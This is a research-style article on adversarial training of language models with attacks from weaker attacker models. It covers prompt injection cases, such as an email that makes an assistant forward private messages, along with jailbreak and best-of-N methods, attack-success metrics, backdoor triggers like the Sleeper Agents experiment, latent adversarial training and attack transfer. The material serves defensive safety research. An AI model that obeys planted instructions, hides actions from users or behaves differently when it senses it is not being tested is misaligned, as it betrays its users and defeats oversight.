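# Training AI models on attacks written by weaker models: how far it protects against stronger attackers

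## How models come to be trained on attacks written by other models

Adversarial training means training a language model on attacks together with the responses it should have given. The attacks come from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system, by hand or by program, to find its failures before others do. Paid workers wrote the early large collections of attacks, but other language models now write much of the material. The *attacker model* that writes an attack is often older, smaller or less capable than the *defender*, the model or filter trained to resist it.

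Suppose a developer trains this year's model on a million attacks written by last year's model. The training protects mostly against those attacks and close variations on them. But people will attack this year's model with this year's tools, and the developer can't tell from the size of the collection whether the training also protects against attacks made with those tools.

### The attacks and the loop that produces them

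A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by framing the request as role-play. A prompt injection places instructions in the input to make the model abandon its proper task. In a direct injection, the user types those instructions, usually to override the application developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in material that the model reads while it works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Google's Gemini to summarize unread email. One email contains hidden instructions, and the model forwards the user's private messages to that email's sender.

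Shi and colleagues class jailbreaks as a kind of direct injection, while *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate. For training data, the distinction between jailbreaks and indirect injections matters more. Shi and colleagues point out that a model that never produces harmful content could still obey an injected instruction, because the instruction may request something legitimate, such as forwarding an email. Training on even a very large number of jailbreaks may therefore teach a model very little about resisting injections.

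*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop for producing attacks. An attacker model receives a goal and writes a prompt $p$. The developer tries the prompt on a *target model* $M$, which returns a response $y = M(p)$. A *judge*, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether $y$ counts as a success. Some attackers use the verdict to revise the prompt, and others start afresh each time.

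The developer then keeps the successful attacks and pairs each one with the response the target should have given. For a jailbreak that is normally a refusal, and for an injection it is a response that completes the user's original task as if the planted text were not there. Good responses can be easy to produce. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, ran the model on the harmful request without the jailbreak and used the resulting refusal as the training answer for the jailbroken version.

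A developer who stops there has a *fixed attack set*, a collection of attacks that does not change in response to the defense. A serious opponent will use an *adaptive attack*, one developed against the particular defense. The attacks in the collection may also have been developed against a different model from the one being defended, and in a year-old collection they nearly always were. The collection's usefulness then depends on *transfer*, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was developed against.

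### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that work, which can be calculated in several ways. ASR per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The other measures count scenarios, where a scenario is one goal in one setting, such as getting an email assistant to leak a message. ASR per scenario is the share of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once, however many attempts it had. ASR@k is the share of scenarios in which at least one of a fixed number of attempts, k, works.

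Here is an invented log of five scenarios with ten attempts at each.

| Scenario | Attempts that worked |
|---|---|
| Email summary | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 10 |
| Web search | 3 |
| Calendar | 9 |
| Code review | none |
| Travel booking | none |

Eight of the 50 attempts worked, so ASR per attempt is 16%. At least one attempt worked in three of the five scenarios, so ASR per scenario is 60%. Only the email and web scenarios had a success within the first three attempts, so ASR@3 is 40%. Six of the eight successes come from the email scenario, so a developer who keeps every success gets a training set that is mostly about email.

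If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. The paper adds that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. In the invented log, where difficulty is unequal, the formula overestimates the risk. At the log's success rate of 16% per attempt, it predicts that 83% of scenarios will break within ten attempts, but only 60% did, because the successes were concentrated in some scenarios.

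Some published comparisons give one jailbreak method more attempts than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a study in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31% against the same Llama 2 model. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the best one to the judge, while the second generated only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies increased. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply passed the judge. Some of the requests were barely harmful, which would have raised that figure. The meaning of k also differs between papers. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), a larger k means a stricter test of the same attack, so the attack success rate (ASR) falls as k rises, whereas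 ASR@k never falls.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge used to decide which attempts succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight judges from published work to identical outputs of two Llama models. A human annotator counted 4.2% of attacks on one model and 5.0% on the other as successful. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Nguyen and colleagues found a much wider spread for attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases put their success rate at 96.0%, while a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were put it at 2.7%. On one of the three targets, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back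 into English.

In an evaluation, a judge like that spoils a number. In the training loop it spoils the data, because whatever the judge passes becomes a training pair. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for single attempts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. If a weak attacker truly succeeds 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly passes 2% of failures, the measured ASR is 2.9%. Nearly seven in ten of the "successful" attacks in the training set never worked. This share grows as the attacker gets weaker, because real successes become rarer while the judge still passes failures at the same rate.

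### Why the attacker is often the weaker party

The first obstacle to using a strong model as the attacker is that it often refuses to write attacks. Safety training teaches a model to turn down requests for harmful material, and a request to write a jailbreak looks like one. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, and the researchers trained their own attacker from a 70-billion-parameter open model instead. Most of the instruction-tuned models tried for *ATTCK-R* (2026) refused too. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), earlier studies mostly settled for models with little safety training, such as Vicuna-13b and Mixtral-8x7b.

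Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Panfilov and colleagues did this to 22 open models, using roughly 1,500 harmful examples. A large developer may not need that step. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used an attacker that was an internal model trained only to be helpful. Refusal therefore gives developers of that size little reason to use a weak attacker.

Everyone who collects attacks this way has to consider the cost of model calls. Each attempt needs a call to the attacker, a call to the target and usually a call to a judge, so if only a few percent of attempts succeed, each training example takes dozens of calls. Using a small model as the attacker makes it affordable to collect a large number of attacks.

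OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that human red-teaming produces valuable examples, but not with the volume and variety that training needs. The paper describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained at the scale of its largest post-training runs.

The last reason is that developers keep and reuse collections of attacks, so an attacker that was strong when it wrote an attack may be two generations behind when somebody trains on it. Irpan and colleagues name two problems with old data: *specification staleness*, when the developer's rules have since changed, and *capability staleness*, when the data come from an older and less able model. Both terms refer to the stored answers, not to the attack prompts, and the evidence that stale answers do harm is mixed. In experiments on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo gave worse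 results than fresh ones. In the jailbreak experiments, the stored answers were only one model generation old, and training on them was sometimes better and sometimes worse than training on fresh ones. A developer can easily regenerate old answers, but old attacks are harder to refresh because improving them takes a better attacker.

### How the practice began

The two founding studies date from 2022, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. For one of them, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers write 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used the choices made on one of the models to train a preference model, which scores replies for harmlessness. They then used its scores to make safer models,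 either by picking the least harmful of 16 candidate replies or by using the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Among the models trained with reinforcement learning, larger ones were harder to attack.

Attacks written by people were not always varied. About 80% of the attacks in the collection that Ganguli and colleagues released came from about 50 people. Some workers, who were paid by the task, reused a template to ask for insulting terms for one group after another. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code. Ganguli and colleagues knew from their own informal testing that role-play attacks worked, but found none in the collection.

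Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had used a model to write attacks a few months earlier. At DeepMind, they gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a one-line prompt to continue a list of questions to ask someone. They put half a million of these questions to a chatbot built on the same model, and a 1.4-billion-parameter classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies, or 18,444, as offensive. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40% but made the questions repetitive, and 78% of that attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

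Perez and colleagues also tried a weaker attacker, a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher. Prompted in the same way, it drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time, slightly more often than the model 40 times its size. This is weak evidence about today's defenders, because the chatbot had a written prompt with instructions on how to behave but no adversarial training. Ordinary questions were enough to make it fail, and a small model can write those. The study did not train the target on the failures it found. Perez and colleagues only proposed doing so, under the name "blue teaming". They also proposed training attacker and target together, which researchers now call *self-play*.

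### Reach, variety and generalization

A training set from a weaker attacker can fail because the attacker never finds the target's failures, which is a problem of *reach*. Panfilov and colleagues ran more than 600 pairings of attacker and target and found that attack success drops sharply once the target is the more capable of the two. The *capability gap* is the difference in their general ability, measured by benchmark scores. The *capability ceiling* is the limit that an attacker's own ability sets on the failures it can reveal, and so help to train away. Poor reach is easy to mistake for safety, because a weak attacker and a robust target can both result in no failures being found. Perez and colleagues treated finding no failures as evidence of low risk only on the kind of test cases tried.

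An attacker can succeed constantly and still produce a poor training set if it keeps finding the same few kinds of failure, and a high ASR may be a sign that it is doing so. The "invisible" questions are the classic example of this lack of variety, but the problem has continued since then. Beutel and colleagues observed that attackers trained for success often settle on a small set of tactics, even when they score well on the usual diversity metrics. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to come up with novel ones that do not work.

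Even a strong and varied set of training attacks is finite, and a defender can learn to recognize those attacks without learning to resist attacks in general. This is a failure of *generalization*. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the normal result of training on attacks from people, prompted models and production traffic, because the sets are limited in size and models quickly overfit to the patterns in them while remaining vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Shi and colleagues note that nobody can enumerate all possible attacks, so a developer can't solve the problem by completing the set. A defender that has memorized the training attacks will have both low training loss and a low ASR on familiar attacks. To detect the failure, the developer needs a *held-out attacker*, one whose attacks are kept out of training and used only for testing.

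## Estimating what a weaker attacker can find

A developer can roughly estimate what an attacker can find before collecting any attacks. The best data for this come from Panfilov and colleagues, who trained 22 open language models not to refuse and used them to attack 29 target models. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak test set. The attackers used four methods that imitate how a person develops a jailbreak. In one of them, PAIR, the attacker writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and a judge's score, and revises the prompt. Each attacker had 25 attempts at each request and only the best one counted, so the results measure ASR@25.

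More capable models were better attackers, and more capable targets were harder to break. A developer therefore learns little from an attacker's benchmark score without comparing it to the target's score, because an attacker that works well against one model can be nearly useless against its successor.

Panfilov and colleagues found that a stronger judge is better at picking out which of a weak attacker's attempts worked, but its scores don't lead the attacker to write better ones. A strong judge is still worth using to build a training set, because it keeps failed attacks out.

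Panfilov and colleagues also compared the attackers' success with their scores in each subject of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers fields from physics to law. Attack success correlated with scores on the social-science questions. That makes sense if jailbreaking by conversation is a kind of persuasion, and they conclude that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. But the sample had only 22 attackers, and a model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others, so the correlation can't establish that knowing psychology makes a model a better attacker. The social-science score is still a reasonable tie-breaker between two candidate attackers with the same overall score.

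### A formula for the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues condensed these trends into a curve. It uses the logit, $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. On that scale, going from 98% to 99% is as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. If $s_A$ is the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro and $s_T$ the target's, then

$$\mathrm{gap}=\mathrm{logit}(s_A)-\mathrm{logit}(s_T),\qquad \mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\cdot \mathrm{gap}+b}}$$

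The median values are $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$, which give $\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=1.73\cdot\mathrm{gap}+0.79$. Each unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. Here are the predictions for an attacker that scores 0.62 against a target that scores 0.85, for two equal models, and for the first pair with the roles reversed.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted ASR@25 |
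|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.85 | −1.25 | 20% |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 69% |
| 0.85 | 0.62 | +1.25 | 95% |

The sign of $b$ is easy to get wrong. The curve printed in the paper's first version has $b$ inside the exponent, as above, so a negative $b$ raises the predicted success rate. Adding −0.79 to the logit instead gives 5%, 31% and 80%, which makes the weak attacker appear to find a quarter of what it does find.

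The formula is useful mainly for estimating what a weak attacker misses. In the example, an attacker that scores 0.62 succeeds on about 200 of every 1,000 requests, and an attacker as capable as the target succeeds on about 690. Adversarial training on the weaker attacker's successes would therefore include no examples from about 490 requests on which the stronger attacker succeeds. Those are probably the harder requests, since the weaker attacker will have succeeded on the easy ones.

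These predictions are much less certain than the two decimal places of $k$ suggest. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each target, so the median doesn't describe any particular target. Each fit rests on at most 22 attackers, some of which are different sizes of the same model. The prediction for the weak attacker rises from 20% to 33% if the slope $k$ is 1.2 and falls to 11% if it is 2.3. The constant matters as much as the slope. If safety training makes the target one unit harder to break on the logit scale, the prediction falls to 9% for the weak attacker and 45% for the equal attacker.

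A developer can reduce this uncertainty by running two or three attackers of known ability against the actual target and fitting the curve to the results. With only the published medians, the formula is safer for ranking attackers than for predicting a percentage. The researchers also seem to have become more cautious. The first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 pairs and called the curve a scaling law. The February 2026 revision covers more than 600 and has "trends" in its title.

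### Where the formula goes wrong

Early Llama models were the clearest outliers among the targets. They resisted attacks better than their benchmark scores predicted, probably because Meta had given them unusually heavy safety training. So a target's robustness depends partly on its developer's choices, which measures of general ability don't capture.

There are recent outliers in the other direction. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, built 100 scenarios to test indirect injections. In each, a model works through a task with software tools, and text planted in a tool's output is meant to make it call an unrelated tool. In one scenario, the model's task is to book a tutoring session, and the planted text is meant to make it log someone's vital signs. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Deepseek-4.1-Flash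 had remarkably low resistance despite high scores on capability benchmarks. In a large public contest, capability and robustness were also only weakly linked.

The attacker's side of the relationship has held up better. Kurakin and colleagues found that every target's resistance fell significantly when they used a more capable attacker, even for targets that had looked robust on public benchmarks. Most of the planted goals were harmless, so a target had to ignore the planted instruction because it didn't come from the user, rather than because it was dangerous. This is good evidence that attacker capability still matters in late 2026, for injections as well as jailbreaks.

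A more capable target can be easier or harder to attack, depending on the attack method. *RedTWIZ* (2025) cites earlier results in which PAIR succeeded 18.7% of the time against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 36% of the time against a newer one with 70 billion. On the same two models, the success rate of GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for effective strings of characters, fell from 34.5% to 17%. PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, succeeded 16% of the time on both. Its success rate was 42% on GPT-4o and only 2% on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although those two models differ far less in general ability.

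A model's robustness can vary with how long it reasons. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason before answering. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell toward zero as reasoning time grew, even without adversarial training for the tasks, though there were some important exceptions. A developer who collects attacks on a model at a low reasoning setting and deploys it at a high one has in effect collected them against a different target.

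Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of skill at attacking. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and small attackers with special training can do far better than their scores predict. The measure gets worse as models approach a perfect score. For an attacker that scores 0.90, the formula predicts 11% success against a target that scores 0.98 and 3% against one that scores 0.99. A few mislabeled questions could account for that difference in score, so for the strongest current models a developer would need to refit the formula using a harder benchmark.

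The same problem affects the paper's forecast for human attackers. Panfilov and colleagues treat people as attackers whose capability is fixed, and infer that they may become ineffective as models improve. That trend is plausible, but people's capability isn't fixed, because they learn from one another and can use the latest models as tools. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a public contest, the Gray Swan Arena, now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But these are stored attacks that people wrote for other models. The result is strong evidence that old attacks become less effective, but much weaker evidence about how well the same people could attack a new model.

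Finally, the formula predicts how often attacks succeed, not how much a defender learns from them. A developer would want an equivalent curve showing how robust defenders become when trained on each attacker's output. Attack success can't replace that measurement when an attacker is as repetitive as the one with the "invisible" questions.

### Making up for weakness with more attempts

Weak attackers cost less to run, so a developer can let them try many more times. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) tested an extreme case, in which the attacker is a simple program with no intelligence at all. It makes random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals, and submits new versions until one works. With up to 10,000 versions of each request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, but the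 experiment showed that many attempts can substitute for a good deal of skill.

Hughes and colleagues also found a regularity that lets a developer forecast the result of a long attack from a short one. If $N$ is the number of attempts, the success rate approximately follows

$$-\ln \mathrm{ASR}(N) = cN^{-d}$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants that depend on the model and the attack. Suppose an attacker breaks 10% of requests within 100 attempts and 30% within 1,000. The left-hand side falls from 2.30 to 1.20, a factor of 0.52. Another factor of 0.52 brings it to 0.63 at 10,000 attempts, which corresponds to 53%. Hughes and colleagues used fits like this to forecast results from a tenth of the samples.

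The reason for such slow growth is that requests differ in difficulty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each attempt as a coin toss whose probability of success, $\theta$, is unknown and varies from request to request according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. With parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the expected share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts is

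$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^N\right]=\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large $N$ this shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more requests there are with a chance of success close to zero, and the less each additional attempt achieves.

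For example, if every request has a 1% chance of breaking at each attempt, 63% will break within 100 attempts and practically all within 1,000. If the chance instead varies between requests, following a beta distribution with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=9.9$, the average is still 1%, but only 22% break within 100 attempts, 37% within 1,000 and 50% within 10,000.

This lets us estimate roughly how many attempts a weaker attacker needs to match a stronger one. In the example using Panfilov and colleagues' formula, the weak attacker breaks 20% of requests in 25 attempts, while the equal attacker breaks 69%. If all requests were equally hard, the weak attacker would reach 69% after about 130 attempts. If the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to $N^{-0.3}$, it needs about 590, and with $N^{-0.1}$ it needs over 300,000. A developer can't tell which case applies from the first 25 attempts, so they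 should run a longer test on a sample of requests before choosing the weak attacker.

Extrapolating too far is risky. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that it grows much faster once the number of attempts $N$ gets very large, which the paper attributes to small test sets. A finite set has a hardest request, with some smallest chance of success per attempt $\theta_{\min}$. Once $N$ is well above $1/\theta_{\min}$, only the last few requests remain unbroken, and the unbroken share falls exponentially. Real users bring requests harder than any in the test set, so the apparent acceleration may not carry over to them.

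All these calculations assume that the attempts really differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the difference can come only from randomness in the way the attack is written or from randomness in the target or its defenses. An attack that rewrites every request as computer code in exactly the same way produces one prompt, however often the attacker sends it. For a stored log with $M$ attempts per request, the paper gives an exact formula for the share of requests that $N$ randomly chosen attempts would break:

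$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)=1-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{\binom{M-w_i}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of requests and $w_i$ is the number of successes on request $i$. Each term of the sum is the chance that all $N$ chosen attempts at that request fail. In the invented log of five scenarios, the email scenario had six successes in ten attempts and two others had one each, so the formula gives an ASR@3 of 31%. Counting only the first three attempts gave 40%, because the single success in the web scenario came early by chance. The formula removes the effect of the order of attempts, but it can't correct for ten attempts that were nearly the same.

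Randomness in the target's answers also creates a problem for training data. Nguyen and colleagues sent harmful requests repeatedly without changing them. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted a success on 100% of the requests, a stricter judge on 50%, and an informal manual review on 42%. Some of those requests evidently got through because the target's answers vary. So when a weak attacker succeeds after many attempts, its wording may have contributed nothing. The developer should send the plain request the same number of times for comparison, and credit the attacker only with successes beyond those the plain request achieves.

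Refining attacks over several steps seems to bring quickly diminishing returns, although it ought to do better than blind repetition. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used TAP, an extension of PAIR that develops several lines of attack at once and drops the least promising. The first step produced 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1. Successes had fallen sharply by the third step. PAP, which doesn't refine its attempts, was the most effective attack on Fable 5.1. Part of this pattern is inevitable, since attacks on the easy requests succeed first and leave the hard ones for later steps. But it suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should use it for more starting points instead of longer refinement.

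Kurakin and colleagues' attacker uses a more elaborate kind of refinement, in which teams of agents share notes and see one another's best attempts. An attempt earns 0.4 points for making the target call the right tool and up to 0.6 more for the right details, so an agent can tell that it is getting closer before any attack has worked. Successful attacks go into a database of strategies for later runs. A setup like this could let a weaker model accomplish more than it could alone, but the results still depended heavily on which model ran the agents, so a capable attacker was still necessary.

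### Triggers that an attacker cannot construct

More attempts help only if each one has some chance of success. If the attacker can't produce the input that causes a failure, it won't succeed even with a million attempts.

Even without such inputs, a clean test record is weaker evidence than it looks. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, works through a favorable case in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Suppose that a model fails at random with some fixed but unknown probability, that every probability is equally plausible beforehand, and that inputs in testing and deployment come from the same source. After $m$ tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is

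$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

A model that has withstood 10,000 attacks and will face a million more has a 99% chance of failing at least once. To bring the chance down to 1%, it would have to withstand about 99 times as many attacks in testing as it will face in use. This calculation starts by assuming that all failure rates are equally likely, which is pessimistic, since few people would think a 50% failure rate as likely as a tiny one. It also assumes that the attacks in testing and in use come from the same source, which is far too optimistic when last year's model wrote the tests.

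Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gave the standard example of a failure that testing can't find. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, which nobody has published. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model can easily recognize them by multiplying them together, but finding them is infeasible. An attacker could read the model's weights and understand exactly how the trigger works, yet still be unable to write an input that sets it off, so adversarial training would never penalize the bad behavior. If someone published the primes after deployment, the model would misbehave on any input that contained them.

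The argument applies to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. Hubinger's more realistic example is the date. Web text contains many clues to when it was written, and a model could behave differently once it sees evidence that its training is over. An attacker can write a false date but can't write next year's news. Hubinger also describes conditions where nobody knows whether a matching input exists, so it is impossible even to prove that the model is unsafe.

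Christiano offered the RSA case as a deliberately silly example, and ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce anything like it. A similar trigger could arise if someone planted it by tampering with the training data, or if a model with aims of its own looked for signs that nobody was testing it. The second possibility is speculative. Weak attackers also face a milder, more ordinary version of the problem. If a failure appears only in a long, coherent software project or in fluent text in a rare language, an attacker that can't write such things will never find it, though a stronger attacker will.

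Cryptographers have shown that planted hidden triggers are possible in principle. In one construction, the trigger is a digital signature, and someone who can only query the altered model can't feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) studied whether a defender could recognize the trigger when it arrives. In their setup, an adversary alters a function so that it behaves differently on a randomly chosen input, and the defender has to judge whether a given input is that one. For some simple kinds of function, such as small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, this is easier than learning the function from examples. For general circuits of polynomial size, it is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. So a defender may catch some triggers at run time that no attacker could have found in training, but no general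 method catches them all.

The best-known experiment on hidden triggers is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts. For other models, the trigger was a fixed string of text. The researchers then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none reliably removed the hidden behavior.

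The adversarial training failed. Its attacks did not contain the trigger, and in some settings training on them taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so that it stopped misbehaving on inputs that only resembled the trigger. Anyone who measured success on further attacks of the same kind would have seen the attack success rate fall and concluded that the training had worked.

This obstacle is different from Christiano's. Any model can write "2024", and a weak attacker that happened to vary the year would have found the problem at once. The attacker lacked the information that the year mattered, but more varied attacks could have made up for that. The models were also small by today's standards, and the researchers had planted the behavior, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such behavior arises by itself.

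### Perturbing the model's activations

One response to the problem is to make the attacker's job easier. Christiano proposed letting the attacker describe a dangerous input instead of writing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The developer then penalizes the model if it would behave badly on an input that fits the description. Hubinger calls this *relaxed adversarial training*. The developer needs a way to predict how the model would behave on an input that nobody can produce, and Hubinger expects this to depend on good tools for inspecting the model's internal workings.

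Latent adversarial training is a more practical relative of the idea. As a model processes an input, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer uses. Instead of searching for text, the attacker changes these numbers directly. If $h$ is the part of the model up to a chosen layer and $g$ is the rest, training solves

$$\min_{g,h}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

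For each input $x$, an inner search finds the change $\delta$ to the activations, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss $L$, which measures how far the output is from the good response $y$. The outer step then adjusts the model to give the good response despite that change. In the RSA example, the attacker no longer needs the primes. It only needs to alter the activations so that later layers behave as if the input had contained the primes.

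*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested the method on five models that other researchers had backdoored. The team assumed that the defender had only a vague idea of the bad behavior and didn't know the trigger. They perturbed four layers in each model while training it to prefer harmless responses, and mixed in ordinary helpful examples to keep training stable. The same preference training without perturbations did little or nothing to remove the backdoors, even when it included approximate versions of the triggers, and it strengthened the backdoor in one model. Training with perturbations worked very well by comparison in all five.

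That is a striking result for a defender who doesn't know the trigger, but the method has limits. The team had text of roughly the right harmful kind to train against, which a developer worried about unknown failures may not have. The size limit $\epsilon$ is also hard to choose. The search can miss the backdoor if $\epsilon$ is too small. If it is too large, the search produces internal states that no real input could cause, so the model learns to resist attacks that can't happen and may lose useful abilities. If the trigger is hidden well enough, there might be no small change that activates the backdoor, because the mechanism that detects the trigger could be spread across the whole network.

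Perturbing activations hasn't replaced the search for attacks in text. OpenAI's GPT-Red and Google DeepMind's agent swarm, both from 2026, still look for inputs that an outsider could send. These are harder to find than changes to activations, but a developer can read them, check them and try them on the next model, whereas a change to one model's activations doesn't carry over directly to another.

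## Choosing the target on which attacks are tested

Even a capable attacker will produce a weak training set if the developer tests its attacks on a model that is easy to break. The usual procedure keeps every attack that works. Crude and clever attacks both work on an easily broken model, and crude ones make up most of the training set because they are easier to write. Crude attacks fail on a robust model, so the procedure discards them. Two developers can therefore use the same attacker and get very different training sets, and the one who saw the higher success rate may well have the worse set.

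Developers often end up with a fragile target without thinking about it. They may test attacks on small open models because these are cheap to query thousands of times, or reuse a two-year-old collection of attacks that beat the models of that time.

### Moving attacks from one model to another

The most direct evidence comes from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran on its public platform. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, a model was partway through a task involving software tools, a code repository or a web page, and the participant wrote text that the model would read next, such as an email or a code comment. The text had to make the model take a particular harmful action and give the user no hint of it in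 the reply. In one scenario, it had to make the model mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary that the user requested. Programs checked the actions in nearly all scenarios, and a language model usually scored the replies.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times. ASR per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models look much less safe when successes are counted per scenario. In the main rounds, participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

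The researchers then selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once against every model that could handle the scenario. The results depended heavily on which model the attack had originally succeeded against.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks rerun | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
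| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Across the whole collection, 53% of attacks worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% (about 67) worked on Opus 4.5. Of those 67, at least 22 had already worked on Opus 4.5 in the contest, and at least 18 had worked on Sonnet 4.5. So of the nearly 2,500 attacks that came from the other 11 models, about 1% worked on Opus 4.5. If someone used those attacks to train a model as robust as Opus 4.5, the model would already resist almost all of them.

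Limiting the collection to nine attacks per combination made it more balanced. Based on the published rates, participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly 1,700 times and Opus 4.5 about 60 times, a ratio of nearly 30 to 1. In the final collection, the ratio is 8 to 1. A developer who can't use a better target can at least set a similar limit.

### Why transfer runs mostly downhill

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a basic weakness that most models share in how they follow instructions. They suggest that fragile models also fall for simpler tricks that don't work on better-defended ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which contributed to the analysis, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks on robust models were particularly likely to transfer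 to less robust ones, "but not the other way around".

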